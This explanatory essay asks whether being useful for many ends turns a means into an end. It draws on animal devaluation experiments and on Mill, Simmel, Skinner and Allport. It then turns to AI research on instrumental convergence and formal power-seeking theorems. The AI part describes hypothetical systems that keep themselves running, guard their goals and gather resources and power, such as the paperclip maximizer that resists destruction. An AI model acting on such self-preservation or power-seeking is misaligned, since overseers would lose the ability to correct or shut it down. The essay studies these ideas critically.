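# Does being useful for almost everything turn a means into an end?

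## When is a means wanted for its own sake?

Some people keep earning money long after they have more than they will ever spend. They have nothing they plan to buy and often no heir, and they seem to want the money itself. This is odd, because money has hardly any use except to get other things. People also seek knowledge and power for what they bring, and some keep seeking them when nothing more will come of it. All three are useful for almost any purpose, and several philosophers and psychologists have suspected that this is connected to people wanting them for their own sake. The breadth hypothesis is the claim that the more different ends or situations a means is useful for (its breadth), the more likely it is to become an end.

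A means is something that a person, an animal or an artificial agent wants because it helps to get something else. An end, also called an intrinsic or terminal goal, is something they want for its own sake. For nearly everybody, a train ticket is a means and relief from pain is an end. A widely useful means is one that helps with almost any end, as cash does far more than a ticket from Leeds to York. AI researchers call it an instrumentally convergent goal, because agents with quite different ends would converge on it. Many accounts of how a means could turn into an end rely on reinforcement, a change that makes a learner more likely to repeat behaviour that was followed by reward. A rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses it more often, and it need not understand why the food came.

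The psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, expresses the distinction between means and ends in numbers. He describes a decision-maker as having beliefs about what leads to what and a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome. An outcome with a positive number is an end, while one with zero can be at most a means. In his example, someone in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9, and values the chocolate at 10 and the fridge at 0. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, only because it may lead to the chocolate.

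Now suppose that, for one person, opening the fridge had somehow acquired a value of 2 in its own right, making it worth 11 instead of 9. Someone who saw only the walk to the kitchen could not tell this person from one who valued it at 9. If neither wanted chocolate, the difference would show, because the first would still value opening the fridge at 2 and the second would value it at 0. The same thing can evidently be both a means and an end, in different proportions.

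### The persistence test

In the persistence test, an experimenter makes the means useless, lets the learner know this, and watches whether the learner still pursues it.

Psychologists have run versions of this test on rodents for decades, and *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a typical procedure. Rats first learn two actions, one that earns grain pellets and one that earns sucrose pellets. The researchers then give a rat 15 grams of one of the foods for an hour, which leaves it tired of that food in particular. Immediately afterwards, they return the rat to the test cage for ten minutes, where it can perform both actions but neither earns food. They withhold the food because the rat could learn from each pellet, and the test is meant to reveal what it already knows and wants. To check that the feeding worked, they then give the rat both foods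 for ten minutes and measure how much it eats of each. They repeat the procedure with the foods swapped, so that every rat serves as its own comparison.

If the rat wanted to perform the action only for the food, it should now perform it less, and it often does. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour of nutritional drink they had been earning.

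Other animals also keep working for rewards they no longer want. The rats in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* chose a lever for saccharin over a lever for cocaine about three times in four. Over three days, the researchers then used lithium chloride to make some of the rats ill whenever they drank saccharin, and their intake fell from 26.9 ml to 4.3 ml. When these rats were given the two levers again, with neither delivering anything, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever. The aversion had no detectable effect on their pressing.

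For people, the standard example is the miser, which goes back at least to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. We can test whether a miser wants money for its own sake by leaving the money good and removing everything he could do with it. This is a better test than withdrawing his banknotes from circulation, because then the notes would stop being money, and he might throw them away and still love money as much as ever. Suppose the miser knows that he has a week to live, no heirs and no cause he cares about. A debtor offers to repay an old loan if he will get out of bed to sign for it. If he wants money only for what it buys, he has no reason to get up.

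The contrived details in that story point to a real difficulty. A lever that yields one food becomes useless once the rat no longer wants that food, but money keeps some use until its owner has lost every end it could serve. If an experimenter removes one or two of those uses and people still collect money, that is very little evidence that they want it for its own sake. So a careless comparison will make widely useful means look like ends more often than narrow ones, even if being widely useful does nothing to turn means into ends.

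### Three things that look like an end

Someone who saves with no purpose in mind may be saving for needs they cannot yet name. The essayist Gwern makes this point about AI systems in a comment on Alex Turner's post *Intrinsic power seeking*, where he compares savings and spare computing power with no stated use to buying insurance. Insurance is useful even on days when nobody needs to claim on it. Gwern also doubts that the distinction between means and ends matters much for AI.

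To rule this out, the experimenter has to make sure the means has no future use. In a study with tokens, she can announce that the tokens expire at the end of the session and that the last chance to spend them has passed, then see whether anybody keeps collecting. Nobody can do that with a real saver's bank account, but the two motives still predict different behavior. Savings held as insurance should shrink when the risk shrinks, for example when a government takes over the cost of medical care. Someone who loves money for itself has no such reason to save less.

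A learner may also keep using a means because it has not found out that the means is useless. Rigoli recounts an experiment that Balleine published in 1992, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed one group until it was full and kept the other hungry. When pressing brought no food, both groups pressed equally often. This did not show that pressing had become an end for the full rats, because they stopped after a few trials once it brought food again. They had only ever eaten this food when hungry, and had to taste it on a full stomach to learn that it was worth little to them in that state.

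The remedy is to give the learner that experience before the test and then check that it worked. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports teaching rats to avoid a food in the home cage and measuring whether they also avoided it in the test box, since an animal might treat the two places differently. The rats avoided it in both, but they did not press the lever any less. Researchers can ask people directly. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, participants ate their fill of either M&Ms or Fritos, and rated from 0 to 20 how much they wanted each snack before and after.

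That leaves the rats in the lever-insertion study hard to explain. They pressed the lever even though they knew the food was bad, but it would be strange to conclude that they had come to love pressing levers. The paper's title suggests that the lever's arrival in the cage, a conspicuous event, sets off the pressing. A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers in this way, whatever the consequences. Rigoli notes that when the reward loses its value, animals with short training tend to stop, while those with long training tend to carry on.

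Habit is probably the most serious of the three confounds, because the basic persistence test cannot detect it. An animal acting from habit keeps going, and so does an animal pursuing an end, but they differ in whether they will do something new. A glossary in *The amygdala* describes a procedure for testing this. The experimenter first pairs a cue, such as a tone, with food. She then gives the animal two levers it has never used, one of which produces the tone and the other nothing. If the animal learns to press the lever that produces the tone, even though no food comes, the tone itself is rewarding the pressing. Habit cannot explain this, because the lever is new to the animal.

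*Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) reports the clearest animal case of a means becoming an end. Rats first learned that a cue went with sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, so that the rats associated it with sickness. When the rats were later given a new lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it. Wanting the sugar water could not explain this, because it had lost its value, and neither could habit, because the lever was new. Rigoli counts the result as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself, and he cites a later study by Burke and colleagues in support.

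Older work by Rescorla, which Rigoli also describes, adds a qualification. Animals learned that a light went with food, and afterwards that a tone went with the light. When the food lost its value, the animals stopped reacting to the light but kept reacting to the tone, which had never been paired with food. Rescorla measured reactions to the cues, while Parkinson and colleagues measured work to obtain one, so the results do not strictly conflict. Rigoli interprets a cue learned directly from food as partly a means to it and partly an end, and a cue one step further away as no longer dependent on the food at all.

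The other qualification is that the rats may have wanted a feeling and used the cue to get it. Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned Reinforcement can be Mediated by Either Outcome-Specific or General Affective Representations*, found that such a cue can work either through the particular food it stands for or through a more general feeling. But if wanting the feeling makes the cue a mere means, then food and everything else that feels good are means too, and only feelings could ever be ends. The persistence test shows only whether the learner still wants the thing once its original use has gone.

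Habit is harder to assess as a rival explanation in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory. In one of them, participants pressed keys for snacks over one day or three, guided by abstract pictures on a screen. Three days is short compared with a working life, though, and a shopkeeper who still unlocks the door at seven each morning after forty years may well be acting from habit. The new-action test also applies easily to him. If he sells the shop and then teaches himself to trade shares, knowing he has no use for the profits, habit does not explain the trading.

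A learned end may also fade. Rigoli says that animals gradually stop working for a cue they repeatedly meet without food, though he thinks the cue may still motivate them in other surroundings. An experimenter who tests too late can therefore miss an end the animal had earlier.

### Whether breadth was the cause

A learner that passes all these checks has turned a means into an end, but why it did so is a separate question. In the animal experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, the cue became an end even though it had almost no breadth and was paired with only one kind of food in one kind of cage.

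Some things become ends without being useful for anything. Rigoli describes a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek in which children aged three to five received plastic discs for correct answers. At first the discs did not improve their performance. After watching other children receive discs, they did better when they earned discs themselves, although a disc had never brought them anything. Rigoli suggests that the children adopted a goal they saw in their peers.

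Such cases are compatible with the breadth hypothesis, which only claims that breadth makes the change more likely. But they show that finding an end among the widely useful means is weak evidence for the hypothesis. People handle money every day, for example, so it has followed and preceded more rewards than almost anything else they own. They also see everybody around them trying to get it, and some of its appeal may come from an inherited taste for status or security. Any of these could make money an end even if its breadth played no part. Isolating the effect of breadth would require two means that match in how often they lead to rewards, how large those rewards are and who else wants them, but where one serves many ends or situations and the other serves few. The persistence test could then be run on both.

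Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, comes closest to stating the breadth hypothesis as a formal theory. He proposes that the brain looks for rules or goals that bring basic rewards, such as food or esteem, across many contexts, and then pursues the best of them everywhere. His example is Alexander the Great, who chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury:

| Where Alexander is | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
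|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Palace | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Agora (public square) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The numbers are made-up probabilities that each goal's behaviour brings a reward in that place. Conquest does best overall, so Alexander adopts it, and he then rallies the nobles for war even in the palace, where drinking would reward him more. The example illustrates how someone could keep pursuing a means where it is no longer the most useful, but the equations only pick out the goal that brings the most reward across contexts. Rigoli adds the proposal that the brain then treats this goal as an end, and the breadth hypothesis needs evidence for that step.

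Rigoli counts a means as broad if it is useful in many situations, even if it brings the same reward in all of them. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner's "generalised reinforcer" is instead a learned reward that goes with many different basic rewards, such as food and water. A coin that buys only bread, but in every town, is broad in Rigoli's sense and narrow in Skinner's. In his 2025 review, Rigoli treats it as established that a means can become an end, but he is much more guarded about breadth. He writes that tests of Skinner's version have given it modest support at best, and that nobody has yet systematically tested his own version.

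## What did Mill, Simmel, Skinner and Allport think turns a means into an end?

The idea that a means can turn into an end is much older than these experiments. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill used it to defend his claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. People plainly desire other things too, such as virtue and money, but Mill answered that these begin as means to happiness and later become part of it.

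### Association

Mill thinks a means becomes an end by association. Money, he says, is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and is worth only what it buys. But people so regularly get what they want by having money that the pleasure spreads to the money itself, until having it makes them happy and failing to get it makes them unhappy. Mill's evidence is that people often want to own money more than they want to use it, and that this desire keeps growing as their desires for the things it could buy fade. This is suggestive, but an old man who saves more as his appetites decline may simply be afraid of falling ill.

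In Mill's account, a means can become an end without being useful for almost everything. His general rule covers anything that helps to satisfy our basic desires or is "otherwise associated with" doing so, so a means to a single pleasure would qualify if the association were strong enough. Mill does say that power and fame help enormously with our other wishes, and that their association with "all our objects of desire" makes people want them so intensely. But he says that virtue becomes an end by the same process, and he doesn't claim that virtue is useful for everything. He thinks people first wanted it because it led to pleasure and, above all, protected them from pain. Breadth can strengthen an association, but perhaps only because a thing that is useful for everything occurs alongside pleasure more often, and Mill does not separate breadth from frequency.

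The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill had contradicted himself, because if people desire money for itself, then pleasure is not the only thing they desire. Moore seems to be right, since a coin is not a pleasure, and calling it part of someone's happiness only hides the difference. But the objection damages Mill's proof much more than his psychology, because association could still make people want money for itself.

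Mill also thought that the will grows out of desire but can later become independent of it, so that people keep doing things from habit that they no longer want to do. On his account, a hoarder who takes no pleasure in his hoard and would not mind losing it is acting from habit and does not value the hoard as an end.

### Motives that outlive their origins

The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt described a related process, which he called the "heterogony of ends", in a passage on the website Classics in the History of Psychology. He held that acting on a purpose always has unintended effects, which prompt new motives that change the old ends or add to them. The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued more radically that an adult's motives no longer depend on the needs they grew out of. He was attacking theories that trace everything people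 want to a few instincts or, in the case of psychoanalysis, to sex.

Allport's best-known example is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea as much as ever, or more. In another example, a woman looks after a child she did not want because she is afraid of the neighbours and the law. Years later she stands by him, although he has become a criminal who is using up her money and strength. Allport compares such motives to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it.

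He also cites animal studies, which are weaker evidence than he thought. Some rats learned a task while hungry and kept performing it after eating their fill. Others kept taking a long route to their goal for a time after learning a shorter one. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats cleaned it off. A month after the study began, they were still cleaning their ears a great deal, though a microscope showed no irritation. All of this could be habit, and none of these studies, as Allport reports them, included a new-action test.

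The sailor is better evidence in one respect, because he lives far from the sea, where no familiar deck or harbour triggers an old routine. But he is an illustration, not someone Allport studied, and he may miss his shipmates or his youth rather than the sea.

The instinct theorist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of this idea by the psychologist Robert Woodworth. If a means can become an end, McDougall argued, the skills people practise most should become their strongest motives, yet hardly anybody walks, talks or gets dressed just for the sake of it. Allport conceded the point and revised the theory to say that a skill motivates people only while they are still perfecting it. A learner is eager to drive, but once driving is automatic it becomes a way of getting somewhere. Allport thought art, science, religion and love can hold people for a lifetime because nobody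 ever fully masters them.

Allport's explanation is a rival to the breadth hypothesis. Money, knowledge and power are useful for almost anything, but a person can also always get more of them. To find out which property matters, one would need to compare means that have only one of the two. For example, chess is useful for very little but a player can always improve, while driving is useful for many purposes but most people master it within a year or so. Allport would expect more people to love chess for itself, whereas the breadth hypothesis implies that, other things being equal, more people would love driving for itself.

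McDougall's examples are also a problem for the breadth hypothesis, since walking and talking help with nearly everything. However, Allport admits in a footnote that some people enjoy walking or talking for its own sake. If finished skills can also be ends, it is hard to say what Allport's theory rules out.

### Why money more than other things?

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1978), in *The Philosophy of Money*, first published in German in 1900, begins with an explanation that would apply to any means. People have limited attention, and someone with a long task ahead does best to concentrate on the next step and forget the goal. Treating the means as the end is therefore often the most efficient way to reach the end. This happens more as technology and the division of labour put more steps between people and what they ultimately want. Simmel adds that value tends to spread between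 connected things, as when readers overrate a great poet's minor works. Up to this point his account is close to Mill's, and it doesn't depend on how many ends a means serves.

Simmel brings in the number of uses when he explains why money is the most extreme case of a means becoming an end. Other things being equal, a tool with more uses is more valuable, and money has more uses than any other tool. He concludes that a sum of money is worth more than any single thing it can buy, because its value also includes the freedom to choose something else.

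The owner of money can also choose when to spend it. Simmel imagines someone exchanging fish caught in summer for furs to wear in winter. The fish can be eaten today but will spoil by tomorrow, while the furs will keep but are no use yet and could be damaged before the cold comes. Money can be used right away, like the fish, and will keep, like the furs.

All of this only makes money a very good means. The freedom to choose is valuable to someone who may use it, so a person who keeps money for that freedom still wants it for what it can do. To explain how money becomes an end, Simmel needs the further claim that the craving for money must grow as money becomes more purely a means. As money buys more kinds of things, it loses any particular character of its own, and he thinks that for most people it ends up as the supreme purpose.

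Simmel's most persuasive reason for thinking that money becomes an end is that unspent money is a form of power. A pianist who is not playing still has an ability that other people lack. Money is a similar ability, and an unusually reliable one, since its owner can be almost certain it will work when he wants to use it. Spending it would exchange that power for one particular thing, so a miser who enjoys the power has a reason never to spend. Simmel uses this to explain avarice in old people, who he thinks still care about power after pleasures have lost their charm and ideals no longer move them. Mill had noticed the same pattern, but association alone does not explain why the desire grows at that age.

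Simmel also argues that money cannot disappoint people who want only to have it. A house or a spouse may turn out different from what one hoped, but money has no hidden qualities. The many others who wanted money as a route to happiness are likely to be badly disappointed, and he thinks that for them it stops being an end once they have it. So even on his view, being useful for almost everything does not reliably make something a lasting end.

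Simmel doesn't think a means has to be useful for many things to become an end, either. In ancient Greece and the Middle Ages, he says, people valued land for its own sake, not only for the income and security it gave them. At the height of Greek civilisation, selling it was an offence against one's children and ancestors. Being hard to exchange for other things seems to have helped make land special. Simmel also describes collectors who lock away precious objects and never enjoy them. He is best understood as claiming that no other means has become an end as completely as money has.

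If so, the more money can buy, the more people should want it for itself. Simmel finds that the ancient Greeks, who used money mainly for consumption, were less inclined than modern Europeans to treat it as an end. But he also says that the desire for money is strongest when religion and other ultimate purposes have weakened, as in the decline of Greece and Rome. If money came to buy more in the same centuries in which religion weakened, we cannot tell from the historical record which change made people want money for itself.

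### A reward for every need

B. F. Skinner reached a similar conclusion without mentioning power or freedom. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; put online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), he starts with a hungry pigeon and a light that comes on whenever it gets food. The light becomes a reward itself, like the cue that Parkinson and colleagues' rats worked for. The effect is stronger the more often light and food go together, and weaker if the food comes too long after the light.

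Food gives an experimenter control only over a hungry animal. Skinner argues that a generalised reinforcer, one that has been paired with several basic rewards, avoids this problem because the learner is likely to lack at least one of them. Money is his prime example. Suppose a person has five basic needs, each pressing 30% of the time, independently of the others. A token paired only with food will work 30% of the time, while a token paired with all five rewards will work whenever at least one need is pressing, which is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83% of the time.

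That explains why money is such a dependable incentive, but it doesn't make money an end. Evidence that it is an end would have to come from the other 17% of cases, where the person lacks nothing and the argument gives no reason for the token to work at all. Skinner does claim that generalised reinforcers eventually keep working when the basic rewards no longer follow. His examples are people who play games of skill for their own sake, bullies who enjoy submission they make no use of, and a miser who may starve rather than part with his money. In a later book, *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he repeats that money reinforces people even when they do not exchange it.

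But these are observations, and Skinner does not derive them from his theory. They also seem at odds with his statement that the pigeon's light quickly loses its power once the food stops. Perhaps money's many uses help because the rewards it buys hardly ever all stop at once, so each purchase renews its appeal. In that case money keeps its appeal because it is still useful, whereas the persistence test requires that it no longer be useful. Psychologists later tested the theory in the laboratory.

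Of the four, only Simmel and Skinner treat breadth of use as a cause in its own right, and they would disagree about particular cases. Someone who has never used money might receive a banknote and correctly believe that it will buy almost anything. On Simmel's account, the note should appeal to him at once because it gives him a choice, whereas on Skinner's it should have little appeal until it, or something like it, has brought him rewards.

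If a man who has used banknotes all his life learns that the government has withdrawn them, Simmel should expect the notes to stop attracting him as soon as he believes the news, because they no longer give him any power. Skinner should expect some of the attraction to remain for a while, because he insists that a generalised reinforcer is only a physical thing with a certain history, and neither the notes nor their history has changed.

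| Author | What turns a means into an end | Does breadth matter? | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Pleasure spreads to things that regularly go with it | It can make the desire more intense, but a narrow means can become an end too | Things that accompany pleasure for years without people ever coming to enjoy them for themselves |
| Simmel | People concentrate on the means and lose sight of the goal; with money, they also come to enjoy the power of unlimited choice | Yes, because more uses give the owner more power | Money comes to buy many more kinds of things, with little else changing, and people are no more likely to want it for itself |
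| Skinner | A learned reward that has gone with several basic rewards goes on working without them | Yes, because the learner usually lacks at least one of them | A reward that has gone with many basic rewards lasts no longer, once they stop, than one that has gone equally often with a single reward |
| Allport | An activity becomes a motive of its own while people are still perfecting it | No | People lose interest once the original reason has gone, or love finished skills as much as unfinished ones |

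## How can one measure how widely useful something is?

Simmel and Skinner both thought that money is unusually appealing because it can be used for so many things, but neither tried to measure how widely useful it is. Testing the breadth hypothesis requires a way to tell which of two means is more widely useful. Most of the work on this problem comes from AI researchers and philosophers who wanted to predict the behavior of a very capable AI system whose ends they did not know.

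### From lists to a number

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any highly capable system would have reasons to keep itself running, preserve its current goals and amass resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, explain the first with a system whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It does not value its own survival, but it predicts there will be fewer paperclips if somebody destroys it.

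The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives Bostrom's list as self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. To qualify, something must raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Skinner and Rigoli emphasised these two kinds of breadth separately.

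Money is a resource, and knowledge is close to cognitive enhancement. Power is on neither list, but Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many if not all of the proposed items are forms of power or ways of getting it.

The items on a list of widely useful things are open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, for example, argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. A list also doesn't show which of two items is more widely useful, or how far something not on it falls short.

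Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the list with a number. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, an agent moves between states, and a reward function, which represents a goal, assigns a number to each state. To find the power of a state, one draws a reward function at random, works out how well a perfect agent starting from that state could do by it, and averages the result over all the reward functions:

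Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R(s) is the reward that the reward function R gives for being there. V(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by their probability.

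The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. A reward of 1 at every later step would add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ therefore turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first opens onto a hallway with one exit, leading to a room where the agent will stay for good. The second opens onto a hallway with three exits, leading to three such rooms. The hallways carry no reward, and the reward for each room is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently, with every value equally likely. The power of a hallway is then the average reward of the best room the agent can reach from it. For the first hallway this is the average of a single draw, 0.50. For the second it is the average of the largest of three draws, 0.75. (In general, the largest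 of n such draws averages n / (n + 1).)

Another measure is the share of reward functions for which a door is the better choice. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, and three are behind the second door, so the second door is better for three quarters of reward functions. This share matches the second door's average of 0.75 only because the first door leads to a single room. If the first door led to two rooms, the averages would be 0.67 and 0.75, and the second door would be better for 60% of reward functions.

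The two figures can even rank options in opposite orders. In an example by Turner and colleagues, one route has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but the first is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. The first route leads to three outcomes, but the other reaches two of them sooner, so the first is a detour unless the agent wants the third.

Turner and colleagues' average also mixes how many ends a means serves with how much it helps with each. If a tool adds 0.05 to the best achievable reward for each of ten equally likely goals, it raises the average by 0.05. A drug that adds 0.5 for one of those goals and nothing for the other nine raises the average by the same amount, though only the tool is widely useful. Anyone testing the breadth hypothesis should report the share of goals that a means helps with as well as the average gain. Both can be calculated by comparing the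 same state with and without the means.

### What knowledge is worth

This measure leaves out knowledge, because the agent in the formula always knows which state it is in, where every action leads and which outcome it wants. Turner and colleagues warn that many real-world tasks are not like this. They point out that some course of action would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery.

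The usual remedy is to calculate the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before she chooses. Suppose a woman in the hallway with three exits knows what is in each room but not which exit leads to which room. She has to pick at random, so her average reward falls from 0.75 to 0.50, the same as in the hallway with one exit. A map would be worth 0.25 to her.

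The breadth of a piece of knowledge is the share of ends for which it has some value, and knowledge can have value only if it might change what somebody does. A map of the hallway would help people reach almost any room they preferred, but news that one room is damp would help only someone who might otherwise have chosen it. Knowledge in general may be about as broad as a means can be, but most facts are useful for very few ends. A study of whether people want knowledge for its own sake therefore has to specify which knowledge.

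Tarsney notes that free information cannot reduce a person's options, because she can ignore it and do whatever she would have done without it. In 1966, I. J. Good published a closely related theorem that free information never has negative value for someone who maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities). Getting real information takes time and effort, so the theorem does not imply that everyone should always want more of it.

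Gallow describes an agent that would give up paperclips, the only thing it wants, to stay ignorant. The agent will soon have to decide whether to hand over one paperclip. Yesterday an infallible predictor gave it 100 paperclips if it was going to hand one over, and none otherwise. The agent can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. If it hears the prediction, it will see no point in handing one over, so the predictor will have given it nothing. If it stays ignorant and follows the decision theory that recommends whatever it would be most glad to learn it had done, it will hand one over and finish with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips.

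The case works only because the prediction depends on what the agent later does. It falls outside Tarsney's model, in which chance events have fixed probabilities. Train timetables and medical textbooks do not depend on their readers' future choices in this way, so the exception probably matters little for most of the knowledge people want.

### Which ends, and in what world?

All these figures depend on which ends go into the average. Turner and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that if the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

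Their main results avoid part of the problem by swapping rewards between rooms. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the highest number behind the second door. So the second door is better in three quarters of the assignments, whatever the numbers are. The averages of 0.50 and 0.75, by contrast, depend heavily on the numbers. If each room had a 1% chance of being worth 1 and were otherwise worth nothing, the averages would be 0.01 and about 0.03.

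This argument still counts all 24 assignments equally, and Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others. Thorstad (2024) makes this one of his main objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that people design AI systems, so what matters is which goals the designers' choices are likely to produce. Designers may find it hard to choose the right goals, but that claim needs a separate argument.

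Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these values swapped would rob her, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, the great majority of ways of assigning values to the options favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

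He also shows that the count depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. In his version, a network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent might count sheep, replaces the shutdown state. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is the best choice at least as often as going anywhere else. Similarly, if we replace the single room behind the first door with 100 rooms that differ only in how many sheep are in them, the first door becomes the better choice in 100 out of 103 cases.

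The natural reply is that hardly anyone would care how many sheep there were. This seems right, but it is a claim about what agents want, and the theorem was supposed to work without one. Every way of counting outcomes seems to assume something about which differences matter.

This is a serious problem for someone trying to predict the behavior of an AI system with unknown ends, but much less so for a psychologist who wants to know whether broad means become ends more often than narrow ones. She knows roughly what people want, and with rats she can decide which foods a token can be exchanged for. She should therefore measure breadth over the ends her subjects actually have, without averaging over every possible goal.

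Gallow begins his criticism by distinguishing what is useful to have from what is worth getting. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he does not intend to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first. This is a good objection to the step from "power is useful" to "AI systems will seek power". It does little to weaken the breadth hypothesis, which concerns how many ends a means serves, because a man may come to love money that he never had to work for.

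Gallow then asks what a rational agent with random ends would do. He assumes that we should expect no possible world to satisfy the agent better than any other, and that we can learn nothing from how much it likes one world about how much it likes another. He proves that, in a one-off decision between any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This result doesn't refute the idea of widely useful means. In the doors example, each of any two rooms is equally likely to be the better one, yet three of the four possible best plans begin with the second door.

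Gallow himself finds that when agents will have to choose again later, random ends bias them towards acts that leave them more choices. They are also biased towards preserving their desires and leaving less to chance. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, and he argues that having more choices later is different from having any of these. The biases may be modest. In one of his illustrations, where three acts leave different amounts to chance, the agent's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

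In an online reply to critics, Gallow said that any objection should be to his way of spreading probability over desires. He had used the most natural one he could think of, and he asked what the alternative should be. Tarsney answers by requiring only that the distribution not favour any outcome over another, not rule out any goal, and assign zero probability to an agent being indifferent to everything. He then proves results that hold for every such distribution.

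Suppose a means lets an agent bring about everything it already could, and more. An agent with random ends is then more likely than not to choose it. If the means extends what the agent can do in every direction, it helps with whatever the agent wants, so the agent is certain to choose it and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Money, energy and computing power come close to this, though Tarsney admits that it takes a good deal of idealisation to say they help with every end.

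This approach often gives no answer. £50 in cash is more widely useful than a £50 voucher for one shop, because the cash will buy everything the voucher will and other things too. But a car and a medical degree each allow things that the other does not, and without knowing someone's ends we may be unable to say which is more widely useful. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power, or by any other widely useful means, can cover all the options an agent might face. He thinks the ranking is more informative where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

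How widely useful something is depends on the environment as well as on the ends. Even the voucher comparison assumes a shop that takes cash. A banknote is useful for almost everything in a city, but on a mountain it is useful only for lighting a fire. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. An experimenter can avoid this problem too, by describing the environment in which her subjects learned.

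### Useful in principle, reinforced in practice

A means may also be useful without the learner ever discovering it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one state leads to two outcomes, both easy to find. Another leads to three, but only one is easy to find. The other two each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number, so an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never reach them. If the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, the second state has more power in principle (0.75 against 0.67) but less in practice (0.50 against 0.67), because the agent finds only one of its outcomes.

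To deal with this, Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the best possible behaviour in their formula with the best behaviour the agent knows. Knowledge then raises power, because the agent can do more as it learns about its environment. In a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents behave optimally. They argue that many ways of making decisions, including ones that learn from experience, still tend towards power if they are "retargetable", which roughly means that one can redirect them from one outcome to another.

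These refinements bring the measure closer to real learners, but they still describe what a learner could do for a range of possible goals. Reinforcement acts only on what a learner has done and been rewarded for, so it reflects a means' usefulness only as far as the learner has used it. Money in a trust fund the heir doesn't know about is as widely useful as any other money, but it has never brought him a reward.

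For this reason, a test of the breadth hypothesis also needs a measure of practical breadth, based on the learner's history. Suppose Anna and Ben have each spent 100 identical coins. Anna spent ten on each of ten kinds of thing, while Ben spent 91 on bread and one on each of the other nine. Both have used coins for ten ends, but Ben has used his almost entirely to buy bread.

One way to express this is to square the share of coins that went to each end, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. For Anna this gives 1 / (10 × 0.1²) = 10, and for Ben it gives 1 / (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²), or about 1.2. Both have 100 rewarded uses, so comparing people like them would separate breadth from frequency. The same formula works for situations, using the share of coins spent in each place. A coin that buys only bread, but in every town, would score 1 for ends and up to the number of towns for situations.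 Both measures still have the sheep problem, because someone has to decide whether bread and rolls are one end or two.

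## How could reward in many situations make a learner value the means itself?

Anna and Ben each got something for all 100 of their coins. If Anna is still more likely to end up loving coins, ten kinds of reward must have changed her in a way that one kind did not change Ben. AI researchers have given the most exact accounts of how this could happen, because they have to write learning rules that a computer can follow.

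### How credit travels back to a means

Suppose a learner picks up a coin, takes it to a shop and gets bread. Only the bread is a reward, and it comes some time after the learner picked up the coin. Credit assignment is how a learner decides which earlier states or actions deserve credit for a reward.

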